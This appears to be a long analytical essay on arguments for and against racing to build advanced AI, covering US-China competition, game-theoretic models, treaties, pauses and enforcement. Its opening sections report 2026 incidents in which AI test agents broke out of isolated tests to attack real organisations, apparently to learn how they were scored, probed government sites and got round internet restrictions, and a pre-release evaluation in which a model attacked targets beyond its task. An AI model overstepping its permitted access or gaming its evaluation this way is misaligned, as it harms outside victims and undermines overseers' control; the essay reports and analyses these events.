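The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are some of the best evidence on how quickly AI developers notice and correct their errors. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, published an investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 1,200 agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

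Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month OpenAI revealed that its agents had also probed American government websites, as the Associated Press reported, and another of its agents got round its internet restrictions during training.

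An accelerationist can read these events as evidence that trial and error works. Nobody is known to have died, and the damage was small compared with what the developers learned. No legislator would have thought in advance to write a rule about how test agents talk to one another. The companies published what happened, let outsiders investigate, and paused some of their work. Disclosure also seems to have become faster. Anthropic took more than three months to disclose its first incident, while OpenAI disclosed the one during training within about five days.

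Critics can point out that the organisations the agents attacked had not agreed to take part in the trial. They also argue that the attacks could have been foreseen, since researchers had warned for years that an AI might break out of a test. Andreessen dismissed such warnings in 2023, saying that AI has no goals and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. But the agents attacked a company to understand their test better, and they didn't need to be alive to do that. McCune's proposal to regulate only the use of AI would not have helped, because all this happened during training and testing.

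Some evidence also suggests that the developers hadn't fixed the underlying problem. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation and with some of its safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version has those safeguards on, so these figures don't measure how often such attacks would happen in practice. But they suggest that the tendency was growing along with the models' abilities.

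The evidence on detection seems to fit the critics' reading better, because OpenAI identified its agents only after the victim had gone public, and incidents that nobody noticed are missing from the record. The companies could still stop the agents once they knew, which fits the accelerationists' reading better. Neither Thierer's argument nor Andreessen's covers what people should do about an AI system they can no longer stop.

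## The argument that a rival will get there first

Many people who take those dangers seriously still oppose slowing down, because they think someone worse would then build the technology first. In the United States, the feared rival is nearly always China. Politicians in both parties make the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China", and cites similar statements by Joe Biden and by senators from each party. Altman asked the Senate in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

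Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version in June 2024, in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate every rival.
2. China is trying to build it, or will try once its leaders understand what it is worth.
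3. China's government would use that power worse than America's would.
4. The United States is more likely to be first if it goes faster.
5. So the United States must race, and must win.

Mateusz, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis, complains that advocates usually discuss the argument's conclusion but not most of its premises. He adds that a country can win an arms race and still end up worse off than if there had been no race.

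The American government makes a less dramatic version of this argument. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. It compares AI to the space race and predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This prediction is easier to believe than Aschenbrenner's first premise, but it gives less reason to hurry, because a country can lose a lead in exports and win it back.

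If the aim is to stay ahead of China, the argument also supports some restrictions, such as rules that keep spies out of AI labs, even when those rules inconvenience engineers. Aschenbrenner wants power stations to need fewer permits, but he also wants AI labs to guard their secrets more closely and work with the intelligence services. He would accept a six-month delay at a critical moment to make the system safer. The Action Plan calls for tighter export controls and for testing the most capable models for national-security risks.

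### Whether a lead would be decisive

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. By his figures, the ground war lasted 100 hours and the coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so that a lead of a year or two would give as great an advantage as the coalition had. If AI took over AI research and improved itself very quickly, which he calls an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough.

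The Gulf War shows that better technology can destroy an army, but not that the winner can then run the other country. Mateusz points out that America later failed to do that in Iraq and Afghanistan, as it had in Vietnam.

China also has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile launchers, and that swarms of tiny drones could disable the missiles. In a collection from RAND, an American research organisation (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*), the political scientist James Fearon doubts such a strike would work, because the attacker could never rehearse it under real conditions and the defender could add decoys or move its weapons at random. Even if an attack had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, independently of the others, at least one would survive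 nearly two times out of three.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's AI, but doubt that it would overwhelm one whose AI was only slightly worse. A large lead is hard to keep, because a rival can steal the model. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where only the top level would stop a determined attack by a major state.

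Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A seven-month lead would be decisive only if something like an intelligence explosion happened, so the first premise depends mostly on how fast AI can improve itself.

### Whether China is racing

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could catch up "if and when" the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", though he didn't claim that China was already racing. He said it could do so by stealing American algorithms and building faster. In a decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

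The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further that November and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission cited no evidence for its claims about China's intentions. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concluded that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on investment supports the view that China is racing to build AGI. He also thinks that talk of a race is itself harmful, because it creates mistrust between countries that need to cooperate.

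Other evidence supports this. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at 109 billion dollars in the United States and 9 billion in China, though this leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. Since 2023, Chinese companies have also had to register public chatbots with the government and assess their security. That year, China's rules on launching a chatbot were stricter than America's, although Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, had said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation".

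None of this rules out a secret programme. China might also be spending less because American export controls deny it the best chips, in which case its spending would be weak evidence of what it wants. Some Chinese companies do aim to build AGI, even though the government hasn't announced that goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective. Still, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), written after two more years of rapid progress, found that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

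Critics fear that if the United States races to develop AI, China will start racing too. Aschenbrenner would answer that China will notice what AI can do regardless of what the American government says. He is probably right, but China's leaders would still have to decide how to respond, and they would have more reason to hurry if the American government had announced that it meant to win.

Aschenbrenner has better evidence that China would misuse superintelligence. He cites China's mass surveillance and its detention of about a million Uyghurs, and he fears that robot soldiers and police that always obeyed would make a dictator impossible to overthrow. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that it would be better for a liberal, democratic America to win. But they argue that a system able to defeat every foreign army could also overpower Congress and the courts, and that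 only a few people would control it. A government in a race would build it quickly and in secret, leaving little chance for anyone to object. The Pentagon's attempt to punish Anthropic for refusing to allow mass surveillance suggests that this worry is plausible, though it doesn't make the two governments alike.

### Two small games

Game theory can show when distrust alone makes a country race. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for one of them. The other country's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

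| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better when

4p > p + 2, which means p > 2/3

Both countries would prefer that neither raced, but each will race if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

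If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p whatever p is. Both countries race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

So a lot depends on whether winning alone is better than a world in which nobody builds superintelligence for now. An advocate who expects to control the system and use it well will prefer to win. Katzke and Futerman disagree, because the winner may lose control of the system or provoke a war while racing to build it. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a country, racing while its rival holds back 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back while its rival races 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance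 that its rival will too. They chose the numbers to illustrate a trust dilemma, so they don't show that the world is in one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the value of mutual racing, because a race makes disasters more likely, and lower the value of racing alone until it equals that of mutual restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their numbers, racing still looks like the safer choice at that stage, because a country that races does as well as one that holds back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races.

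Their better argument is that a country's choice affects what its rival does. If the rival in the prisoner's dilemma above is certain to race when the first country does, racing yields 2, not 5. Holding back yields an expected 4p, where p is the chance that the rival responds by holding back too, so holding back is better if p is more than one half.

A race could also be worse than losing. If the payoff for mutual racing in the first game fell below zero, a country should hold back even if it knew its rival was racing. The physicist Arthur Compton took this view when considering whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Few governments would agree. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a state that sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per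 cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the state considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will go ahead.

### How much safety a race leaves

These games treat racing as a yes-or-no choice. In *Racing to the Precipice*, which first appeared in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman instead asked how much safety each competitor would give up to win.

In their model, each of n teams has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's s is also the chance that its AI avoids a disaster that ruins everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad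 as a disaster.

The level of safety that teams settle on depends on what they know (and is never more than 1):

- If they know nobody's capability, even their own, s = μ/(ne).
- If each knows only its own capability, c, then s = c/(ne − e + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

The table works out the average risk of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

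| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make a disaster more likely because a team's caution matters only if it wins, and with many rivals it probably won't. Information can raise the risk because a team that knows it is weak will cut safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. In this model, knowing nothing is never riskier than knowing something. For some values of μ and e, though, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own. Less enmity also lowers the risk. If e falls to 0.5, the two-team risks in the table become 0, 19 and 23 per cent.

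Both sides can use these results. The formula Δ/e supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a big lead lets the leader be careful. But a country that speeds up doesn't gain a lead if its rival speeds up too, and politicians who describe defeat by China as the end of freedom are increasing e. The teams could also be companies. Competition among several American labs would make the race more dangerous even if China dropped out, which is a problem for anyone who wants both a safe American lead and unrestricted competition at home.

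The model leaves out war and regulation, and assumes that safety work always slows a team down. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since customers avoid products that misbehave.

### When the assumptions are true

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would be decisive, a race to build it would be catastrophic. They don't try to refute the premise.

An American project that could end China's ability to defend itself would threaten China's survival, so China would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this, and find a problem with each. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and America wouldn't need to race either. America might keep the project secret, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and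 large data centres are hard to hide. Or China might hold off from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close, and neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

They also argue that a decisive lead requires AI to improve extremely fast, which is when people would find it hardest to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

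The argument about war is less certain than the one about control. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, and think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that America risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. A country might attack because it feared that its missiles would soon be useless, even if Fearon is right that they wouldn't be. Similar fears of waiting too long shaped war plans before 1914.

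Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He writes that a neck-and-neck race would leave no margin for safety, and that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous". He proposes that America get far enough ahead that China knows it has lost, and then offer China a deal. America would share the benefits and stay out of China's affairs, and China would accept limits on the technology. This might work if the lead appeared before China had time to react. But a lead large enough to make America careful would also give China good reason to attack, and China would have to trust America to keep a deal it could break without being punished.

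In *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Katja Grace, an AI researcher who surveys experts about the technology's future, compares accelerationists who get their way to a dog that escapes onto a road. The dog has beaten its owner, but whether it has really won depends on how dangerous the road is. Grace was writing about accelerationists and their critics, who mostly want the same future and disagree about the facts. The comparison fits two rival countries less well, because they also disagree about who should be in charge. It does fit if the winner loses control of its AI, since that would kill Americans and Chinese alike. One reader replied that some accelerationists know about the risk and race anyway, because they think the future would be worse if an adversary built superintelligence.

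### Treaties and cheating

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", mainly because he thinks cheating would be too easy. A country could sign, start a secret crash programme and win before anyone could respond. He argues that nuclear arms control worked better in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of weapons, so a cheat who built a few more gained almost nothing. Cheating on an AI treaty could gain a country far more if a lead of a few months is decisive.

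The prisoner's dilemma above shows how good inspectors would need to be. If a country breaks an agreement to hold back and nobody notices, it races alone and gets 5. If inspectors detect the breach early enough for the other country to catch up, both race and it gets 2. With a chance q of being detected in time, cheating is worth 5 − 3q on average, which is less than the 4 it would get by keeping the agreement if q is above one-third.

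So inspectors can be imperfect, even if winning alone is the best outcome, but they have to be quick. Aschenbrenner expects that a secret project could get out of reach in a few weeks, in which case detecting it after two months would be useless.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of *The Manhattan Trap*, lists ways to detect violations of an agreement not to race. Intelligence agencies could watch electricity use and construction, auditors could check what data centres were computing, and chips could report how they were being used. But inspections can also expose unrelated secrets, which is one reason arms-control treaties are rare. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI.

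Katzke and Futerman take their test for arms control from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that it works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones and the technology isn't built into the wider economy. Writing for RAND, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. The exception looks doubtful now, since the companies that say they are aiming for superintelligence also sell their models to the public and use similar data centres for both purposes. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it separate hardware. That could prevent some misunderstandings, but it wouldn't stop a company from building superintelligence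 for civilian use.

The RAND contributors also disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows how capable the other's AI is. She would shorten that period by developing AGI quickly and openly, with published test results and visible use of computing power. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, replies that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves.

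Kreps's argument depends on both speed and openness, but a country that is racing has good reasons to hide its work. She concedes that an open country could fall behind a secretive one. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, openness about capabilities can also make an accident more likely, though Kreps is mainly worried about war, which is not part of the model. Inspectors could avoid some of the conflict between speed and openness if they checked whether a country was keeping an agreement without revealing how capable its AI systems were.

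### American policy in 2026

The American government says it is in a race, but it hasn't always behaved as if the winner would dominate the world. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that American companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. That same week he agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters said the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Selling the chips for that reason makes sense in a contest over market share, but it would be reckless if a few months' lead in superintelligence could decide who dominates the world.

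Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month, after he met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to the Express Tribune. The two governments planned to hold the next exchange by November.

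On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The same day he promised never to "stifle" AI. In October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

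The incident channel could prevent a war that nobody wanted. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network by themselves, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could use the channel to say that it hadn't ordered the attack. But this would only work if Beijing believed it, and a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing.

AI Frontiers had proposed talks between the two countries in April 2025 and suggested that Trump's style might suit such talks. But it called for the talks to lead to inspections and for Trump to oppose any attempt to build superintelligence, at home or abroad. The agreements announced in September don't limit how fast either country may develop AI.

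Some of the race's early supporters have changed their emphasis. In 2024 Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left America without an equal. When he called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also wanted global cooperation. Trump answered that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

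## The argument that slowing down is impossible or more dangerous

When Trump refused to slow development, he assumed that a slowdown was possible. Some accelerationists doubt this because they think a useful technology arrives whatever governments do. Others think a slowdown is possible but would make people less safe. They argue that a dangerous jump would follow it, that it would keep humanity in a risky period for longer, or that only an oppressive authority could enforce it. The first view conflicts with the second, because nobody would need to warn against a slowdown that couldn't happen.

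### Whether AI's future is already fixed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the fullest case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, an American company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where any barriers people put in its way only delay the water.

Barnett and colleagues point out that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Civilisations with no contact also came to resemble each other. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, money and cities with a grid of streets. They conclude that a technology appears soon after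 the earlier steps are in place, no matter who takes the last one.

In their view, countries can do without a technology only if something else does the job nearly as well. Nuclear power has substitutes such as coal, but nuclear weapons have none, and many countries built them. They add that Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the early nineteenth century, and that the American government failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. They argue that AI capable of replacing workers would make a country so much richer that any country without it would soon fall far behind.

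Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs knew about wheels and put them on toys but didn't use them for transport. He also argues that no evidence could disprove the theory, because if a technology appears, its advantage must have been decisive, and if it doesn't, the advantage must have been too small. The economist Matt Clancy finds evidence on both sides. The number of possible technologies is enormous, and those that get an early lead, often by luck, tend to keep it. But if only a few of them are useful, different societies could still end up with similar ones.

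The simultaneous discoveries are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody was trying to prevent them. They show that the telephone didn't depend on Bell, but not that it would have appeared in 1876 if every government had banned it. Predictions that technology must follow a certain course also have a mixed record. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They add that predicting a race can help cause one, because people who believe a transformation is coming feel pressure to get there first.

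Barnett used to be less certain. Kulveit notes in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that in 2023 Barnett described a related future as very bad and gave reasons why people might still avert it. The essay's claim is also narrower than its title. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They doubt only that people can permanently give up a decisive one. Most critics of the AI race ask for a delay, and in Bostrom's models the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years.

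### Cloning, gene splicing and the ozone layer

People have held back from some technologies. In 1996, Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned cloning people, although the United States never passed a national ban. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person, even though Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2017.

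Holding back from human cloning was fairly easy. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so the first attempts to clone humans would probably cause many miscarriages and sick babies, and nearly everyone who wants a child has other ways to have one. Barnett and colleagues answer that any competitive advantage from cloning would take decades to appear, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence. They are right that this makes cloning a poor guide to AI, which earns its developers money immediately.

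Recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms, is a closer comparison. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments, partly because they feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes might escape. Biologists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, because the feared accidents hadn't happened.

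Critics of the AI race want something similar, a pause while researchers work out how to continue safely. Berg's pause held because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and a scientist who waited lost only a few months. AI developers depend on investors, and a few months' delay might cost them billions. An accelerationist can also argue that the biologists' fears were unfounded. But the biologists couldn't have known that in 1974, and they lost little by waiting.

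The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted a technology that was already in refrigerators and spray cans worldwide. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Every country has now joined the treaty, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99 per cent. Members agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, scientists detected the rise in air measurements and traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions later fell.

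This case partly supports Barnett and colleagues, because manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals. But some of the substitutes weren't ready when governments began to act, and the threat of a ban gave companies a reason to develop them. Drago says much the same about renewable energy, which cost far more than coal until governments subsidised it. He hopes that AI designed to assist workers could substitute for AI that replaces them. Barnett and colleagues expect the assistive kind to be outcompeted, because a cleaner with better tools can still be in only one room at a time, while a factory can build a thousand robots for a thousand rooms.

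Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, as was the case with CFCs. But air sampling can reveal secret CFC production, not a secret training run. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for a technology that gives its owner power over others, and even there restraint has had some success. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

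### What builds up during a pause

Another argument against a pause is that it would create an overhang, meaning a buildup of unused capacity. Factories would keep making chips, and researchers would keep finding better ways to use them. When developers resumed training large models, they would have far more computing power than before, and AI might improve too quickly for anyone to adapt. Altman used this argument in February 2023 to suggest that building AGI sooner could make its arrival more gradual.

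*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how large the jump could be. In its scenario, going from an AI that can do all programming to one that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed. A lab's computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A lab that paused for a year and then continued as usual would start with four times the computing power and finish in about 11 months. The pause would delay the more capable AI by only about five months, and everyone would have less time to study each new system along the way.

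But the lab doesn't have to use its extra chips to go faster. After waiting a year, it could follow the original 18-month schedule with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. An overhang is therefore a reason to limit speed after a pause as well as during it.

Gan calculates what a lab could gain by putting all its computing power into safety research at first, then returning to its original schedule while still giving safety everything it can spare. He uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of losing control of it. His policy cuts this to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. But the 75 per cent is a judgement, and nobody has measured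 how much a month of research improves safety. If the improvement is less than about 57 per cent of what Gan assumes, no policy can keep the monthly risk below his limit and finish within a year of the original date. That year matters because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need about that long to catch up.

Critics also object that racing itself adds computing capacity. In 2024, a year after he warned about spare chips, Altman was reportedly trying to raise trillions of dollars for new chip factories. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a model where better AI increases economic output, which pays for more computing power. The paper also notes that better algorithms have historically depended on more computing power. A pause that reduced investment would therefore leave a smaller overhang than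 one that investors expected to end soon.

Nuclear testing jumped in this way after a pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. But the three countries agreed on a partial test ban two years later, so the jump didn't make restraint impossible.

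### Getting through the danger quickly

Aschenbrenner, whose case for racing China relies on a decisive lead, has also helped develop an argument for speed that doesn't mention rivals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who want humanity to survive should usually want faster technological progress. Their simplest model assumes that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on which technologies exist. Progress takes humanity through a series of technology levels, and people who move twice as fast spend half as long at each one. If δ(A) is the yearly risk at level A, and v is the speed of progress at that level, the cumulative risk is

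X = ∫ (δ(A)/v) dA

and the chance of survival is e^(−X). Doubling v everywhere halves X. Acceleration helps only if safer levels lie ahead, because otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Standing still is also fatal in the end, since even a small yearly risk adds up if it never goes away.

Suppose humanity faces a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year until it reaches safety. Over 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent. If faster progress shortens the period to 50 years, the chance falls to 4.9 per cent. But hurrying might also add a one-time risk, for instance because developers release a powerful AI before they have tested it properly. If that risk is about 4.9 per cent, the gain disappears. Humanity would have a 95.1 per cent chance of surviving the one-time risk and the same chance of surviving the 50 years. Its chance of surviving both would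 be 90.5 per cent, the same as its chance of surviving 100 years of slower progress.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why later technology might be safer. As in Jones's model, people become willing to give up more income for safety as they get richer. Risk can then rise at first and fall later (a Kuznets curve), provided that the value of extra money shrinks fast enough. In one of their examples, the yearly risk has reached 0.1 per cent and is still rising when civilisation leaps forward by ten years. The leap raises civilisation's chance of long-term survival, which was about 65 per cent, by about 0.7 percentage points. A one-time risk of just over 1 per cent from the leap itself would cancel the gain.

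Aschenbrenner published a version of this argument alone in 2020. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in this version, faster growth makes each year more dangerous at first, but makes people rich enough to concentrate on safety sooner. Harris's *Summary* (2023) reports an objection from the philosopher David Thorstad that the 2020 version tied risk to consumption instead of technological growth. In the 2024 version, risk depends on technology.

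If the danger comes instead from inventing new things, as in Bostrom's urn analogy, the result depends on how strongly the yearly risk rises with the speed of progress, which the model represents with an exponent, ζ. The table shows what happens if progress becomes twice as fast and people take no extra precautions.

| ζ | Yearly risk | Years at each level | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | half | half |
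| 1 | twice as high | half | unchanged |
| 2 | four times as high | half | twice as high |

If each invention carries the same risk however quickly it arrives, ζ is 1 and speed doesn't change the total risk. For AI, ζ could well be above 1, because faster development leaves less time to study each system. A sensible government might respond by spending more on safety, and faster progress could then still lower the total risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example where safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and can't keep up. In that example, fast progress makes a catastrophe certain, while slow progress leaves humanity some chance of survival.

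In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026) adds that there can be a speed beyond which faster growth raises the total risk. The paper therefore gives a reason not to stop all progress, but doesn't show that AI should develop faster than it does now.

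Advocates have used the model anyway. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post, presents it as a reason to think that faster AI may be safer. But in the model every technology speeds up equally, including vaccines and methods for controlling AI, which doesn't happen in a race to build the most capable AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that they aren't arguing against regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner. They mention Andreessen's manifesto and say that their paper doesn't support him if he thinks people should never give up much consumption for safety.

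### Who would enforce a slowdown

A slowdown that covers everyone needs an authority to enforce it, and accelerationists fear how that authority might use its power. The investor Peter Thiel has warned that fear of technological catastrophe could bring a world government to power. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, raised a related objection when Amodei called for new AI laws in November 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

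The worry that enforcing a slowdown could lead to tyranny is reasonable, but fast development could lead there too. *AI acceleration* discusses the possibility that China building superintelligence first might result in what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "world in chains", a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. To reduce the risk of tyranny, a slowdown would need to give its enforcers less power than superintelligence would give the winner of a race.

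How much power enforcers would need depends on how many people could break the rules. Training one of the most capable AI models currently takes a large data centre, so inspectors could watch a limited number of sites and leave everyone else alone. International inspectors already monitor uranium enrichment this way. But the task gets harder as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. If the same happened to today's best models, a training run that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 14, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary offices. A delay of a few years is therefore much easier to enforce without mass surveillance than a permanent ban.

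The wording of a law also affects how much power officials get. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build the next one, and would let an agency extend the wait. A fixed wait would leave officials little to decide, but the power to extend it indefinitely would let them halt a company they disliked. Congress could limit that power by letting companies appeal to a court and by making the law expire unless renewed.

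### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. In August OpenAI announced it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But he noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement, so any of them could still overtake the others.

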